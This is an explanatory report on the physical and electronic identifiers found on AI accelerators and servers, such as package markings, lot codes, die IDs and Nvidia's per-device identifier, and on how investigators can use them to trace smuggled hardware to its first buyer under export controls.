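# Physical and electronic identifiers on AI accelerators and servers, and their use in tracing hardware to its first buyer

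## What does tracing an AI server to its first buyer involve?

An AI server is a computer built around accelerators, processors that do the arithmetic for AI models. The best-known accelerators are the data centre graphics processing units (GPUs) of Nvidia, an American chip designer. Manufacturers mark this hardware at almost every stage of production. They etch codes onto chips with lasers, write numbers into the silicon, put serial labels on circuit boards and cabinets, and store identities in firmware, the built-in software that runs the hardware. They do this mainly to manage quality, repairs and warranties, but the same marks can help an investigator trace a machine to its first buyer.

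Most of the interest in such traces comes from export controls. In August 2022 the US government announced licensing requirements covering exports to China of two Nvidia accelerators, the A100 and H100 (Nvidia 2026). Smugglers have supplied the Chinese market since then. In *Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority*, Grunewald and Fist (2025) estimate that between 10,000 and several hundred thousand AI chips were smuggled into China in 2024, with a median estimate of about 140,000. The range is wide because they had to extrapolate from press reports of individual cases. They lacked data that could lead directly to enforcement, namely who exported the chips, who took part in the deal, and the serial numbers of the devices.

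Suppose customs officers find a server with eight H100 GPUs in a country where nobody had a licence to import it, and the person holding it has no invoice. The question of who first bought the server can have more than one correct answer, because a server consists of products inside other products, which different companies made and sold.

### How the hardware nests

A die is a piece of silicon that does a GPU's computing. Nvidia designs its dies, but foundries such as TSMC in Taiwan and Samsung in South Korea produce the wafers, the silicon discs that a factory later cuts into dies. One or more dies then go into a package with stacks of memory, which Nvidia buys from SK Hynix, Micron and Samsung. "A chip" usually means this package. Contract manufacturers, including Hon Hai (Foxconn), Wistron and Fabrinet, assemble and test the final products.

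The package sits on a module, a circuit board that plugs into a larger board. In a typical eight-GPU server, the larger board is an Nvidia HGX baseboard. The H100 version holds eight GPUs and four NVSwitch chips, which pass data between the GPUs. A server maker mounts the baseboard in a chassis and adds the remaining parts. Nvidia's published component list for its own eight-GPU server, the DGX H100, includes two Intel processors and two solid-state drives for the operating system. Each of those parts has its own maker, so each may also have a different first buyer.

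Other companies build competing servers around the same kind of board. Lenovo's product guide *ThinkSystem NVIDIA HGX H200 141GB 700W 8-GPU Board* describes eight GPU modules on one baseboard inside the company's SR680a V3 server. The Taiwanese manufacturer Gigabyte lists a range of these servers on its product page *HGX & OAM Server*. The name on the front of a seized server is therefore often not that of the company that designed its GPUs.

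Servers in a data centre are held in tall cabinets called racks. The rack became a product in its own right with Blackwell, the generation of GPUs that Nvidia launched in 2024. One Blackwell design connects 36 central processors and 72 GPUs in a single liquid-cooled system.

### Who counts as the first buyer

The first buyer of an item is the first customer to whom its maker sold it. Tracing a GPU means finding Nvidia's first customer for it. Nvidia counts as the maker, even though a foundry made the die, because treating the foundry as the maker would only identify Nvidia as the first buyer. Nvidia typically delivers its data centre hardware as modules, subsystems or whole racks, so the module is usually the smallest piece that has an outside buyer.

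| Level | Who makes it | Usual first buyer |
|---|---|---|
| Die | A foundry, to Nvidia's design | Nvidia |
| Package | Nvidia's contractors | None; Nvidia typically sells it as part of a module or something larger |
| Module or baseboard | Nvidia, through contract manufacturers | A server maker, distributor, system integrator or cloud company |
| Server | A server maker such as Gigabyte or Lenovo, or Nvidia itself | A reseller, cloud company or other operator |
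| Rack | A server maker, or Nvidia through contract manufacturers | A reseller, cloud company or other operator |

Nvidia's accounts make a similar distinction between direct and indirect customers. Direct customers buy from Nvidia itself. They include server makers, distributors, system integrators (firms that assemble other companies' parts into working systems), and some cloud companies and AI developers. Indirect customers buy Nvidia products through direct customers. Gigabyte sells to indirect customers. It buys Nvidia processors and integrates them into finished servers, as TechSpot's *Gigabyte says server with banned Nvidia chips found in Shanghai was shipped* (2026) explains.

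In this example, the seized server's chassis bears the name of a server maker, A. Nvidia sold the baseboard with its eight GPUs to A, which built the server and sold it to a reseller, B. B sold it to a data centre operator, C, and the server later left C's possession. If an investigator gives Nvidia a serial number from one of the GPUs, Nvidia can identify A from its sales records, and if the investigator gives A the server's serial number, A can identify B from its own. Both answers are correct, but neither identifies C. The GPU trace adds very little, because A's name was already on the chassis.

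The size of Nvidia's direct customers makes a GPU trace even weaker. In the financial year that ended in January 2026, one direct customer accounted for 22 percent of Nvidia's $215.9 billion revenue, or about $47 billion, and another accounted for 14 percent. An investigator whose trace ends at a company of that size still has to find one server among everything the company built and sold on. The direct customer's home country is also a poor guide to where the hardware went. Customers headquartered in Taiwan accounted for $42.3 billion of Nvidia's revenue that year, but Nvidia estimates that 76 percent of the data centre portion related to end customers based in the United States and Europe.

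Some direct customers buy from Nvidia and then have an outside system integrator complete the build. If such a customer is a cloud company, this order is reversed, because the GPU trace leads straight to the operator and the chassis label leads to an integrator that may never have owned the GPUs. For Nvidia's own DGX servers, the two traces should agree, because Nvidia sold both the GPUs and the server. A claim that somebody "first bought the server" is therefore clear only if it specifies which item they bought and from whom.

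### From a mark to a name

A trace has three steps: read a mark, match it to a record, and name the buyer.

An investigator can work from a sharp photograph of a label or a document that lists serial numbers, but normally has to power up the hardware to read a number stored in the silicon. One wrong character in a copied number may produce no match or, worse, identify the buyer of a different unit. Access is often the harder problem. Grunewald and Fist point out that the open-source researchers who uncovered large-scale smuggling of chips for Russia's war in Ukraine relied on Ukrainian soldiers to collect the Russian hardware, and that nobody in China has a comparable incentive to expose smuggled servers.

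Outsiders can rarely do the matching themselves, because companies keep their sales records private. Instead, the investigator sends the manufacturer a trace request, which asks who it sold the item with a given mark to. For the seized server, it would make sense to send two requests, one to the server maker with the number on the chassis and one to Nvidia with the GPUs' numbers. If the server maker also kept a build record, which lists the numbered parts in each server, it can check whether these GPUs left the factory in this chassis.

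Even a successful match may not reveal the customer's name, because the company may keep it confidential or disclose it only to the authorities. The customer in the record is whoever placed the order, which can be a purchasing subsidiary or an agent.

How far an investigator gets depends heavily on which mark they use. A mark can serve as an anchor, or firm starting point, if it is unique to one unit, lasts as long as the unit does, and appears in a seller's record.

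Many marks are batch marks, which manufacturers deliberately repeat on every unit from the same group. A date code shows roughly when a factory made a part, and a wafer lot code shows which group of wafers the silicon came from. Manufacturers use these marks to find and recall faulty production, which only requires identifying the group. A serial number is a unit identifier, which the manufacturer intends to assign to only one item.

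A batch mark can still identify a buyer if the whole batch went to a single recipient and somebody properly recorded the transfer. IANSA (2021), a network of organisations that campaign against the illicit arms trade, makes this point about ammunition, which carries lot numbers. The same would apply to GPUs. If a manufacturer sold a batch of 1,000 modules entirely to A, the batch mark would be enough to trace any of them to A. If 600 went to A and 400 to B, the mark alone would give a 60 percent probability that a module went to A, so investigators would need more evidence to identify the buyer.

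Several batch marks together can narrow the list of possible buyers further than one can. Suppose the seized server contains GPUs from two batches, and the manufacturer sold the first to A, B and D and the second to B and E. Only B bought from both. The inference that B was the first buyer holds only if all the GPUs originally went to one customer, which is likely for modules that left the factory on one baseboard but much less likely for a server that someone has rebuilt from spare parts. The manufacturer also has to know which batches went to which customers.

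How long an identifier remains useful depends on which part the investigator wants to trace. A chassis label may last as long as the chassis, but export controls exist because of the GPUs, and a technician can move those to another chassis. The label still leads to the first buyer of the original chassis, who may have had nothing to do with the GPUs now inside it. A mark on the GPU module stays with the module when it is moved, and a number in the die stays with the GPU even if its circuit board is replaced.

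The requirement that a seller's record contain the mark is the easiest to overlook, because nobody can check it by examining the hardware. A number in the silicon may be unique and permanent, but it can't be used to trace the chip to a buyer unless a company stored it with a sale, or with a serial number that appears in a sale. A paper label is physically much weaker, but it may be more useful for tracing if its number is also on the packing list.

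### Origins in weapons tracing

The method comes from the study of arms trafficking. The United Nations' *International Instrument to Enable States to Identify and Trace* (2005) defines tracing as the "systematic tracking" of illicit small arms and light weapons from manufacture or import, through the supply chain, to the point at which they became illicit. It commits states to ensuring that these weapons carry unique, durable marks and to keeping manufacturing records for at least 30 years.

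Conflict Armament Research, an organisation that documents weapons in war zones, also applies the method to commercial components. Its investigators photograph every item and log the date and location, according to the organisation's *Field Work*. They then send the manufacturer a trace request with all the markings and photographs, Damien Spleeters of the organisation told a meeting, according to the trade newsletter WTTL. The organisation's *A Case For Tracing* reports 3,087 requests and 1,238 responses from 2015 to 2019, a response rate of 40 percent. In 30 percent of attempted traces, the records were unavailable because the holder had discarded them, reported them as expired or ceased to exist.

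### After the first sale

Tracing under the UN definition follows a weapon to the point of diversion, but a first-buyer trace goes only as far as the first sale. It establishes that a maker sold a particular item to a particular customer, usually with a date, but not who moved the item afterwards. In the example above, B may have sold the server to C lawfully, and a thief may then have stolen it from C. In November 2026, Gigabyte traced servers reportedly found in Shanghai to a Malaysian customer but said it did not know how they had got to Shanghai, according to AsiaOne's *Taiwan's Gigabyte traces banned Nvidia chips reportedly in China to Malaysian customer* (2026).

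Smugglers have good reason to add intermediaries between the first buyer and the final user. Most of the Chinese chip sellers whose press interviews Grunewald and Fist reviewed said that they worked with several distributors, used shell companies abroad and disguised shipments simply, for example by labelling them as tea or toys. These methods leave serial numbers unchanged and do not appear in the original manufacturer's records. US chip firms often do not know where their products end up, which Grunewald and Fist attribute partly to the law. Exporters face criminal penalties only for wilful violations, so they have an incentive to investigate their customers no further than they must.

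The first buyer can also be a front company. According to The Wire China, one such company accounted for about 5 percent of the American server maker Super Micro's revenue between 2024 and 2025, and it allegedly conspired with a rogue executive to get AI chips into China illegally. An accurate trace of a server sold to that company would identify it as the first buyer, but the investigator would still have to find out who was behind it.

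To trace the hardware beyond its first buyer, the investigator has to ask that buyer the same question, then the next one, and each must have a record and be willing to share it. The response rate in weapons tracing gives a rough idea of how quickly the chance of success falls. If three successive sellers each had a 40 percent chance of answering, independently of one another, all three would answer only about 6 percent of the time.

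## What do the marks on the chip package reveal?

A GPU package carries a few lines of text, which factories usually cut into its top surface with a laser. The text identifies the model, the company that assembled the package, the week of assembly and the production lot. It stays with the GPU even when somebody replaces the circuit board, but many GPUs carry the same text, so it does little to identify a particular one.

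### Nvidia's marking format

Nvidia has explained the format of its package marks in notices introducing new laptop GPUs to customers. *N18E-G3, N18E-G2, & N18E-G1 GPUs* (2018) and *N18P-G61-MP2 and N18P-G62 GPUs* (2019) contain the same five-line key.

| Line | Content |
|---|---|
| 1 | Company name |
| 2 | Letter for the assembler, country of origin, four-digit date code, die revision |
| 3 | Nine-character assembly lot number, code for the solder alloy |
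| 4 | Product part number |
| 5 | Status of an engineering or qualification sample; blank on production units |

The assembler is the company that mounts the die in its package. T stands for TSMC, A for ASE and S for SPIL, while B, K and R all stand for Amkor. The country marked is Korea for the Amkor sites with the letters B and K, and Taiwan for all the others. "Taiwan" therefore shows where the chip was packaged, not where the die was made. By this rule, a die that TSMC made in Arizona and packaged in Taiwan would still be marked "Taiwan".

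The date code gives the year and week of assembly, so 2431 means the 31st week of 2024. The silicon was made earlier, usually by some months, and the finished module is sold later.

Other manufacturers use different codes, and an investigator needs the right key for each. In Texas Instruments' code, the first digit gives the year and the second gives a six-week period, according to a reply in the company's support forum thread *Does someone know what 49ZDEN4G3 (in left side) and 55ZRTD4G3 (right side) mean?*. Because the year has only one digit, "49" could mean late 2014 or late 2004. Micron abbreviates the date code and die revision on its smaller memory packages to save space, according to its guide *Product Marks, Product Labels, and Packaging Labels* (2005, revised May 2026).

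Neither of Nvidia's keys lists a two-dimensional code (a small square pattern of dots that a camera can read) or a serial number for the individual GPU.

### Decoding a Blackwell part

TechInsights, which takes chips apart and analyses them, removed a package with the part number GB100-886N-A1 from an HGX B200 board in a Supermicro server. Its *NVIDIA Blackwell B200 Processor Floorplan Analysis* (2025) does not explain the number, but one can work out most of it by comparing it with other Nvidia parts.

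| Characters | Probable meaning | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| G | GPU | Inferred from Nvidia's naming of other GPUs |
| B | Blackwell generation | Inferred; the Hopper equivalent begins with GH |
| 100 | Chip design within the generation | Inferred |
| 886 | Product configuration, such as which parts of the chip are active | Inferred |
| N | Variant of that configuration | Inferred, and the least certain |
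| A1 | Die revision | Nvidia's key documents a two-character die revision on line 2; its use at the end of the part number is inferred |

The Hopper part used for comparison is GH100-888K-A1, which appears in TechInsights' *SK hynix H5VG7HMD83X020R D1z 16 Gb HBM3 DRAM Memory Floorplan Analysis*. It came from a Quanta-made server's Grace Hopper Superchip, an Nvidia product that joins a GPU to a central processor.

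A complete marking would also have a line with the assembler and date. An invented example in the laptop format is "T TAIWAN 2431A1", which would mean that TSMC assembled the package in Taiwan in week 31 of 2024, using revision A1 of the die. Both of Nvidia's notices cover laptop GPUs, so the B200's use of this format is an inference. The inference is reasonable because the format did not change between the two notices and the list of assemblers already includes TSMC, which packages Nvidia's large data centre GPUs.

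The die has its own marking, which is part of the circuit pattern and therefore the same on every die of that design and revision. On the GPU die from a DGX Spark, Nvidia's small desktop AI computer, it reads "NVIDIA [M]2024 (c) T254G-A01", according to TechInsights' *NVIDIA GB10 Superchip (from DGX Spark) Floorplan Analysis* (2026). The M is a notice of legal protection for the chip's layout, and 2024 is the year of that notice, not the date of manufacture. A die made after the computer's introduction in October 2025 would still carry the year 2024.

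The name on a chip's package can differ from the name on its die. The B200 package has GB100 in its part number, but TechInsights identifies the die inside as GB102-A01. An investigator who didn't know this might wrongly suspect that somebody had re-marked the package.

### Where lot codes come from

A foundry processes wafers in groups called lots, usually of 25, the number a standard carrier holds. Each wafer has an identifier near its edge. SEMI, the chip manufacturing industry's trade association, publishes traceability standards for such marks, including T7, which covers two-dimensional codes on the backs of polished wafers. A T7 code measures 1 by 4 millimetres and holds an eight-character wafer number and a two-character vendor code, according to Barcodesoft, which sells software for making the codes. Two more characters let a scanner detect errors.

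A wafer has one such code, so the dies no longer carry it after the wafer is cut. Only stored data then links each die to its wafer. UTAC's *Die Level Traceability Application Note* (2023) describes how the chip packaging company records this link. As a machine moves each die from the wafer to the packaging substrate, the carrier on which the package is built, the system stores the die's coordinates on the wafer together with its coordinates on the substrate. Later machines read the substrate's code and add data from their own steps.

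Packaging companies group dies into assembly lots. They can split one wafer lot among several assembly lots or combine dies from several wafer lots in one. The third line of Nvidia's marking contains the assembly lot number, so it does not directly identify the wafer lot. Texas Instruments instead marks the wafer's lot code, which is the four characters after the date in the forum example.

Only someone with access to the packaging records can connect the lot printed on an Nvidia GPU to the wafers used to make it. Blackwell packages are harder to trace because each contains two GPU dies, which could come from different wafers or even different lots. Some chips also store their wafer lot and position electronically, so they can be traced to a wafer without those records.

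### Does a two-dimensional code identify one unit?

The pattern of dots can encode either a part number that millions of chips share or a number unique to one chip.

Packaging companies offer codes unique to each unit. *Adding Value with Unit Level Traceability (ULT) in Automotive Packaging* (Sattu, 2020) describes this service at Amkor, one of the assemblers in Nvidia's key. A two-dimensional code on top of the package links to data on the individual chip, including its wafer, its position on the wafer and the equipment that processed it. UTAC also marks packages with unique codes, which it uses to track devices after they leave its factory.

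Not every manufacturer marks each chip with its own serial number by default. In 2018, Cypress Semiconductor's *Serial Number Addition to Top Mark for Select Flash and SRAM Parts* announced that the company would add a "unit code" to some of its memory chips. Cypress classed this as a major change and said its purpose was to trace each unit to the assembly equipment that had handled it.

SEMI's standards provide for unique marks but leave much of the detail to the manufacturer. Its *Specification for Device Marking*, known as T19, covers unique identification codes, with optional manufacturing information, on anything from a bare die to a finished package, but doesn't prescribe how to write or read them. Its *Specification for Single Device Traceability for the Supply Chain*, or T23, sets minimum requirements for identifying and tracing a device. T23 is meant for companies from materials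 suppliers to system integrators, and it allows either an electronic chip ID or a two-dimensional package code. SEMI presents its standards as a solution to companies' earlier unwillingness to share information about devices. The standards are voluntary, so they don't show that Nvidia puts a unique code on any particular package.

An investigator with several GPUs can compare the two-dimensional codes on two packages that have the same part number, date code and assembly lot. If the codes differ, they distinguish something smaller than the lot, possibly the individual unit. If they are identical, they are batch marks, or the factory made an error.

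*Optimization of 2DID Marking Process Through Duplicate Elimination* (Urbina, Quinto and Tinsay, 2026) describes such errors at a plant in the Philippines run by the chip maker onsemi. In 2023 the plant recorded five cases of duplicate codes on lead frames, the metal strips that hold chips during manufacture. In the case the paper examines, the marking machine's log contained the same code twice, but the machine raised no alarm. Its software had no check for duplicates, so the engineers added one that compares each new code with those already recorded. The duplicates were on strips, not finished packages, and five cases are little evidence of how common the problem is elsewhere. Still, a manufacturer that answers a trace request should check whether a supposedly unique code appears more than once in its records.

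Even a unique code leads only to a production history unless other records link the package to a module that was sold. The production data may also no longer exist. Amkor keeps it for at least 15 years for automotive customers but only five years for commercial products, according to Sattu. If that five-year limit applied to a GPU packaged in 2020, its records could have been deleted in 2025.

### How far each mark narrows the search

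The size of a wafer lot can be estimated from the size of the die. A common approximation is:

dies per wafer = πd²/(4S) − πd/√(2S)

Here d is the wafer's diameter and S is the area of one die. The first term divides the wafer's area by the area of a die. The second subtracts the incomplete dies around the edge.

For the H100, d is 300 mm and S is 814 mm², so the formula gives 86.8 − 23.4, or about 63 dies. A lot of 25 wafers would contain about 1,600 dies before the foundry removes defective ones, enough for roughly 200 eight-GPU servers. HotHardware's *NVIDIA H100 Hopper GPU With 80GB HBM3 Gets Pictured* reports an independent measurement of 822.88 mm², taken from a photograph, which lowers the result by only about one die per wafer.

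A date code covers far more GPUs than a single wafer lot does. As of December 2025, Chinese customers had ordered more than 2 million H200s, according to SiliconANGLE's *Nvidia asks TSMC to expand H200 production amid strong demand in China* (2025). The H200 is nearly identical to the H100 apart from its larger memory. If Nvidia filled those orders evenly over a year, each week's date code would appear on about 38,000 H200s, about as many as 24 wafer lots could supply.

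This figure is rough, because orders are not the same as shipments and production is never perfectly even. A forecast by the market research firm TrendForce suggests it is at least plausible. The firm expected manufacturers to ship 1.67 million AI servers in 2024, according to TechPowerUp's *News Posts matching #H100*, or about 32,000 a week across all makers and models. 38,000 GPUs would fill about 4,800 eight-GPU servers.

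| Mark | Which GPUs share it | Approximate number |
|---|---|---|
| Marking in the die's circuit pattern | All with that die design and revision | Possibly millions |
| Part number | All of that product variant | Possibly millions |
| Part number and date code | One week's assembly of that variant | About 38,000, on the H200 figure |
| Wafer lot | Those made from the same 25 wafers | Up to about 1,600 |
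| Assembly lot | Those packaged as one group | Unknown; depends on the packaging company |
| Unit-specific two-dimensional code | None, barring errors | 1 |

The assembly lot is the most specific mark in Nvidia's key, but outsiders have no good way to calculate the size of a lot. The figure for a wafer lot gives only a sense of scale.

These are counts of GPUs, but a trace needs to narrow down the buyers. A full lot of 1,600 H200s is worth about $43 million at the $27,000 each that Nvidia reportedly planned to charge. Nvidia's largest direct customer spent $47 billion a year, or roughly $900 million a week. If it had bought only H200s at this price, it would have taken about 20 lots' worth every week. Nvidia could easily sell this customer an entire lot, so the lot code alone might identify it, but knowing the name of such a large customer helps a trace least. A company that buys 20 servers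 needs only 160 GPUs, a tenth of a lot, so it probably shares the lot with other buyers.

### Getting to the marks

Reading the marks is much more disruptive than photographing a label on the chassis. An investigator has to shut down the server, open it and remove the heat sink or liquid-cooled plate that covers the GPU. Thermal paste or a similar material usually coats the surface underneath, and the investigator must clean it off to read the text. The GPU needs a fresh layer before it can safely run again, because an H100 module can draw up to 700 watts.

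The marking in the die's circuit pattern is even harder to reach. The circuit side of the die faces down towards the substrate in these packages, so a laboratory has to take the package apart to read the marking, which destroys the GPU. This is rarely worth doing for tracing because the marking identifies only the design.

Opening the hardware can also destroy evidence. In *GPU authenticity*, a thread on Nvidia's developer forum, the buyer of some second-hand H100 cards describes a "warranty void if removed" sticker over one of the screws. The buyer suspected that the cards were counterfeit or refurbished, partly because of the stickers and partly because the cards' electronic device ID belonged to a different version of the H100. Removing the cooler might have meant breaking a sticker that was part of the evidence. The person who replied recommended authenticating the chip electronically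 instead. Investigators who need to open a module should first photograph its seals, screws and labels.

### Testing whether a marking is original

A seller who passes off a cheaper or used chip as a better one has a reason to change its marking. A common method with plastic packages is to sand off the original text, apply a new black coating and mark the part again.

SAE International, an engineering standards organisation, publishes tests for detecting counterfeit electronic parts. Its *AS6171 Test Methods Standard* (2016) applies once somebody decides to use parts that have an unknown chain of custody, come from a broker or raise other concerns. A second-hand GPU could meet all of these conditions. A companion document, *Techniques for Suspect/Counterfeit EEE Parts Detection by External Visual Inspection*, contains separate methods for detecting re-marking and resurfacing, measuring dimensions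 and examining surface texture with an electron microscope.

Hewett's *Methods Used in the Detection of Counterfeit Electronic Components* describes how a test laboratory in Florida checks for counterfeit parts. The laboratory begins with the outer packaging and a visual inspection, then examines the part under high magnification. It tests whether the marking is permanent, checks for a false coating and scrapes the surface. Later steps include X-rays, electrical tests and decapsulation, in which the laboratory opens the package to expose the die.

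Some of these tests should work better on GPUs than others. Rubbing a part with solvent can remove ink or a false coating, but it does nothing to text laser-cut into silicon or metal. Measuring the package may be more useful. TechInsights gives the dimensions of its GH100-888K-A1 package as 58.40 by 55.20 by 5.48 mm, and a forger who ground away the old marking would make the package slightly thinner and probably leave scratches. X-ray fluorescence, which Hewett also lists, can show which metals are in the solder. Nvidia's keys use "e1" for a particular tin, silver and copper alloy. A different alloy would suggest that somebody had removed the GPU from its board and replaced its solder balls, though it would not prove that they had changed the text.

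The SAE document focuses on leaded components, microcircuits, multi-chip modules and hybrids, and according to it, other parts may need additional tests. A GPU with several dies in one package seems to count as a multi-chip module. The examiner would still need a genuine package with the same part number for comparison, ideally from the same assembler, because factories can mark parts differently.

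Passing the tests means that the text is probably original. It adds nothing about who bought the GPU.

### What batch marks are good for

The date code is the most useful of the batch marks because it sets the earliest possible date for a sale. Suppose a company in China holds an A100 with the date code 2310 and claims to have imported it before the US announced its licensing requirements in August 2022. If the marking is genuine, the claim must be false, because the GPU was assembled in March 2023. An early date code doesn't prove an early import, however, since a GPU with a date code from 2021 may have spent two years in a warehouse or in another country before it reached China.

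Circuit boards often have date codes too, and these can be earlier than the chip's. A collector who posts as yjfy on the retro-computing forum VOGONS lists several Nvidia engineering samples from 2003 with boards older than their chips. On one, the board dates from week 5 and the chip from week 10. This makes sense if the board's code records when a factory made the bare board, which can wait in stock for its chips. An investigator should therefore treat the latest date on any original part as the earliest possible date for the finished module.

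Batch marks can also exclude possible buyers. If the seized server from the earlier example contains GPUs with the date code 2431, its first buyer can't be a customer whose last delivery was in 2023. A part number excludes customers who bought only other variants. Nvidia could apply both filters to its sales records without a serial number. If those records link assembly lots to shipments, it could then use the lot to shorten the list further.

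An investigator can also compare the date codes of the eight GPUs in a server. Modules that left the factory on the same baseboard will probably have date codes within a few weeks or months of each other. If seven date from the middle of 2023 and one from late 2024, the newer one is probably a replacement, and the investigator should trace it separately.

Finally, batch marks can expose a false serial number. The serial number of an H100 card is on a sticker (Nvidia, 2023), which somebody could move to another card. An investigator can ask Nvidia when it built the module with that number and which part it contained. If the record has a build date in March 2023 but the package has the date code 2431, the module with that serial number was not built with this GPU. Either somebody moved the sticker or a repairer replaced the GPU, so a trace from the sticker could lead to the wrong buyer. A match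 is weaker evidence that the sticker is original, because tens of thousands of other GPUs may have the same date code, and a careful forger could choose a sticker from a card with one of them.

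## What identity is written into the silicon itself?

Manufacturers can write a number into the die as well as marking the outside of the package. This die ID, also called an electronic chip ID or ECID, is meant to be different for every die, and software or test equipment can read it. Unlike the text on the package, it survives when somebody sands off the surface and re-marks the chip.

### How a factory writes the number

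Most memory in a processor loses its contents when the power goes off, so a die ID is usually stored in one-time-programmable fuses, which keep their state permanently. Each fuse is a narrow strip of conducting material. A strong enough current breaks the strip or greatly raises its resistance, and the chip then reads that fuse as a 1 instead of a 0. Some chips use antifuses, which start as insulators and become conductors when a high voltage breaks through them. With 64 fuses, a chip can store any one of about 18 billion billion numbers.

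The factory normally blows the fuses during wafer sort, an electrical test done while the dies are still part of the wafer. A machine lowers fine needles onto the contacts of one die, and a tester powers up the die and checks that it works. The tester encodes the die's lot, wafer and position on the wafer as a string of bits, blows the matching fuses, and saves the test results under the same lot, wafer and position. According to Semiconductor Engineering's *Fingerprinting Chips For Traceability*, the ID can also record which test program the factory used.

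After the factory cuts the wafer, each die still holds an electronic ID that records its origin. When the manufacturer tests the packaged chip, it can read the ID and look up how that die performed on the wafer. Engineers use this link to find the causes of failures, for example when all the faulty chips came from the same part of the wafer.

Chipmakers commonly write an identifier into the silicon. Texas Instruments' *Die-ID Registers* describes a 64-bit number that the company programs during the initial device test, containing the lot, the wafer and the die's x and y coordinates. According to Microchip's *Signature*, the serial number in one Microchip product contains the same fields, and software can read it but can't write or erase it.

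A physically unclonable function (PUF) is an alternative to fuses that produces an ID from tiny accidental differences between transistors. One type uses SRAM, a common kind of on-chip memory. Each cell tends to start up as either a 0 or a 1, so the whole block starts with a pattern that is particular to that chip. A few cells are inconsistent, and error-correcting software or circuitry has to filter them out. Semiconductor Engineering reports that designers have been moving to PUFs, largely because the permanent memories used for die IDs are becoming less reliable on advanced manufacturing processes. A PUF's ID doesn't include the chip's lot or wafer, so it is useless for tracing unless the manufacturer reads and stores it before shipping the chip.

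### An example from Nvidia's Tegra chips

Nvidia has published more about the fuses in Tegra, its family of processors for tablets, cars and small computers, than about those in its data centre GPUs. Nvidia's (2013) Linux driver for Tegra defines fuse fields for the vendor, the fab (the factory that made the wafer), the lot, the wafer and the chip's x and y coordinates on the wafer. Ryhel's (2022) start-up code for the same chips combines these fields with a code for the chip model into one 64-bit ID.

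The values below are invented, but the fields and their sizes are real.

| Field | Bits | Invented value | What it narrows the search to |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chip model | 4 | 3 | Tegra124 chips |
| Vendor | 4 | 1 | One vendor, presumably the foundry |
| Fab | 6 | 2 | One factory |
| Lot | 26 | A1B2C | One group of wafers |
| Wafer | 6 | 7 | One wafer |
| X coordinate | 9 | 14 | One column of dies |
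| Y coordinate | 9 | 22 | One die |

The lot code has five characters, each a digit or a letter. Software treats it as a number in base 36, where A stands for 10, B for 11 and so on:

10 × 36⁴ + 1 × 36³ + 11 × 36² + 2 × 36 + 12 = 16,857,156

Joining the seven fields in binary and writing the result in hexadecimal gives 31090138441C1C16. The 3 and 1 at the start are the chip model and vendor. The next eight characters contain the fab and lot, and the last six contain the wafer and coordinates.

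This number identifies a single die as long as the fab never reuses a lot code, because each wafer in a lot has its own number and each position on a wafer holds only one die. The fab has little need to reuse codes, since five characters allow about 60 million of them.

The next die, at x = 15, would have the ID 31090138441C1E16. Only one character is different, so an investigator who copies an ID by hand could easily identify the wrong chip. The two IDs also differ by only one fuse, because 14 is 1110 in binary and 15 is 1111. A blown fuse can't be restored, so a forger could turn the first ID into the second but not the second into the first. Manufacturers can prevent both changes by disabling the programming circuit before the chip leaves the factory.

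Software can misreport an ID even when the fuses are intact. Ryhel's code has a separate branch for each chip model, and the branch for the Tegra210 lacks the instruction that should end it. The program therefore continues into the next branch and returns zero for every Tegra210. An investigator who finds an ID of zero, or the same ID on several chips, should suspect the software first.

Some software hides the fields on purpose. On DRIVE, Nvidia's computing platform for cars, programs receive a 512-bit ID from a function whose name includes "HashedECID", according to Nvidia's *System ECID Information*. The name suggests that the ID is a hash, a scrambled version of a number that is impractical to reverse. If so, an outsider can't extract a lot or wafer from it, and neighbouring dies would have completely different IDs.

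The Tegra driver also covers Grace, the central processor that Nvidia pairs with its GPUs in AI servers, which Linux lists as Tegra241. At start-up, the driver reads the same fuse locations on Grace as on the older chips, which suggests that Grace has similar fields. It then lets other software read only the first 12 bytes of the fuse memory, so an investigator can't obtain the lot and wafer through the driver's normal interface.

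### What is known about data centre GPUs

Nvidia's data centre GPUs report a Per Device Identifier, or PDI. The manual for nvidia-smi, Nvidia's command-line program for monitoring GPUs, describes it as a 64-bit value guaranteed to be unique to each GPU. The manual lists it separately from the board's serial number and the UUID, another identifier that the driver reports.

The best evidence about how a GPU stores its PDI comes from the Tegra194, which has a central processor and a GPU on one die. In a proposed change to the Linux driver, Kartik (2021), in *[PATCH] soc/tegra*, described two fuse entries, pdi0 and pdi1, as a "unique per chip public identifier". A few months later, Kamble (2022), in *[PATCH 1/1] soc/tegra*, assigned both entries to the Tegra194's GPU. Each is 32 bits long, so together they are as long as a data centre GPU's PDI.

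The Tegra194 stores the PDI in separate fuses from the lot, wafer and coordinates, so the PDI may be an arbitrary number with no production data in it. Nvidia could have good reason to prefer that, because competitors could use openly readable lot and wafer numbers to estimate how many chips it makes.

| Statement about a data centre GPU | Status |
|---|---|
| It has a 64-bit PDI that is unique to it | Documented by Nvidia |
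| The driver can report the PDI | Documented by Nvidia |
| Fuses in the die store the PDI | Inferred from the Tegra194 |
| Other fuses hold the lot, wafer and coordinates | Inferred from Tegra |
| The factory writes these values during wafer sort | Inferred from general industry practice |
| The PDI encodes the lot, wafer or coordinates | Unknown; the Tegra194's separate fuses suggest that it does not |

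The inference about fuses is fairly strong because the name and length match and the same company designed both products. Nvidia's larger GPUs could still store the PDI another way.

AMD and Huawei accelerators have comparable identifiers. AMD's Linux driver provides a unique ID for each Instinct accelerator, which stays the same if the accelerator is moved to another machine. Huawei's management library for its Ascend accelerators has a function that returns a die ID. As with the PDI, an investigator would need the manufacturer's help to find out which product left the factory with a given ID and who bought it.

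### Packages with two compute dies

Software normally treats the two GPU dies in a Blackwell package as one GPU, but each die probably has its own ID. Semiconductor Engineering says digital chips typically have an ID in each die, and factories test dies before packaging them because one faulty die could ruin an expensive package.

The nvidia-smi manual defines the PDI as belonging to the GPU, so a Blackwell GPU should report one PDI for both dies. That number could come from the fuses of one designated die, or Nvidia could assign it to the pair. Either number would identify the GPU in an ordinary trace, as long as Nvidia's records contain it, because the dies share a package and nobody can realistically separate and reuse them.

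If a laboratory could recover an ID from only one die of a damaged package, Nvidia would need a record of which two dies went into each package. A packaging company's placement data could supply that record. AMD would need a longer record for each MI300X, which has eight compute dies on top of four base dies.

### Other silicon in the server

The high-bandwidth memory (HBM) next to a GPU has its own IDs. HBM consists of stacks of memory dies. JEDEC's *High Bandwidth Memory (HBM) DRAM* (2015), the industry standard, specifies one test port per stack, shared by all the stack's data channels. Cadence, which sells chip design tools, describes an instruction for this port that returns a unique device ID.

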